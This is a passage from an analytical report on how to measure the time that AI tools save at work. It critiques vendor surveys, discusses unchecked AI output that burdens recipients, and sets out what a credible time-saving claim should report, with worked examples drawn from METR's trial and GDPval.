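Subtracting checking time from the reported time saved is valid only if people left checking out of their estimates. Suppose a report takes 3 hours by hand, and with AI takes 30 minutes to draft and an hour to check. One employee might count only the drafting and say that AI saved 2.5 hours, while another might include the checking and say 1.5 hours. Subtracting the hour of checking correctly reduces the first estimate to 1.5 hours, but it wrongly reduces the second to half an hour because that employee had already deducted it.

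Even if the questions were perfectly clear, the differences between time saved and time spent checking would be too small for the survey to show whether AI saves these people time. If executives overestimate their time saved by 10%, the error is about 28 minutes, enough to turn a gain of 16 minutes into a loss. If they overestimate their checking time by 10% instead, the gain more than doubles.

A survey by Sage, which sells accounting software, found a much heavier burden, with 48% of finance professionals spending at least 15 hours a week on verification and 19% spending more than 30. Sage includes activities such as handling exceptions and governance reviews in the burden of AI, but finance departments did plenty of that before they had AI, so only the additional checking should count against the time saved. By contrast, Insightsoftware, which also sells accounting software, found that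 most users reported saving one to five hours a week, while 20% said checking AI output frequently created extra work and 63% said it sometimes did.

All of these answers require people to estimate how long they would have taken without AI, which nobody observed. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People may also understate the savings, either because they exaggerate how carefully they check in order to sound responsible, or because they forget the hours they would once have spent correcting their own drafts. Surveys are better evidence of whether employees find checking a nuisance than of how many hours it takes. The companies that pay for them also sell business software, so they have a commercial interest in how the problem is portrayed.

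### Costs passed to recipients

A person who skips the check can truthfully report a large saving even though the errors take up other people's time. Suppose Lijo's hasty analyst sends the brief to six colleagues, and each spends 10 minutes puzzling over the two wrong figures. Together they lose an hour, but the analyst's timesheet shows only the 28 minutes saved by not checking.

*AI Debt* collects examples from law, education, publishing and office work of unchecked AI output that recipients, including judges, teachers and clients, have to check or reject themselves. It recommends that organisations keep registers of unchecked work, test citations automatically and give recipients rights against those who send it. Its argument is conceptual, and it does not estimate how many hours recipients lose. Review gates and registers would also take time, which an organisation should weigh against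 the errors they prevent.

Accounting Today describes a September 2025 survey by BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab about "workslop", AI-made work that looks polished but doesn't help get the job done. Of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received some in the previous month. About 40% of it passed between colleagues at the same level, 18% went from employees to their managers, and 16% went from managers to their teams.

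These percentages don't show whether AI increased the total amount of bad work. People also sent each other useless reports before AI, and a recipient may blame AI for a poor document that a person wrote. To measure the extra work passed on to recipients, researchers would have to record how long recipients spend on documents made with and without AI, including time spent asking for clarification and redoing work. If recipients spend an extra 10 minutes on one document in five, they lose an average of 2 minutes per document, so the organisation still saves time if the sender saves half an hour per document.

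### What a credible claim should report

A credible claim of time saved needs measured times for people working with and without AI, preferably with AI use randomly assigned for each task. The times should run from receiving the task to handing over the finished work, so that they include writing instructions, checking and repairs. The claim also needs enough data. Lijo calculates that METR's first trial, with 246 tasks, could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would have required about 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers.

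Someone should then check the finished work from both groups for errors without knowing which group produced it. Hiding the source can be difficult because AI models have recognisable habits. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Graders also agreed only 71% of the time about which work was better. An audit is more reliable if it looks for definite faults, such as a wrong figure or an invented citation. If the AI group was faster but made more errors, the report should include the break-even error cost.

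The report should state which average it uses, because the choice can reverse the result. Suppose AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 20 minutes and shortens a 300-minute task to 180. The time ratios, 2.0 and 0.6, average 1.3, so tasks appear to take 30% longer with AI. But the total time falls from 310 minutes to 200, a saving of 35%. Lijo recommends comparing total hours.

Readers also need to know which tasks the average covers and who chose them. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, so time savings in chat logs may not apply to the rest of their jobs. GDPval avoids that problem by fixing the tasks in advance, but it leaves out work that depends on conversations with colleagues, confidential personal data or a company's own software. Wan and colleagues find that, apart from the inherent limits of chatbots, privacy and company software are the main obstacles to saving more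 time with AI.

Finally, the report should list the people whose time it didn't measure. They may include the colleague who approves the work, the client who finds a mistake, and the staff who prepare documents for the AI, as some planning authorities had to do for PlanAI.
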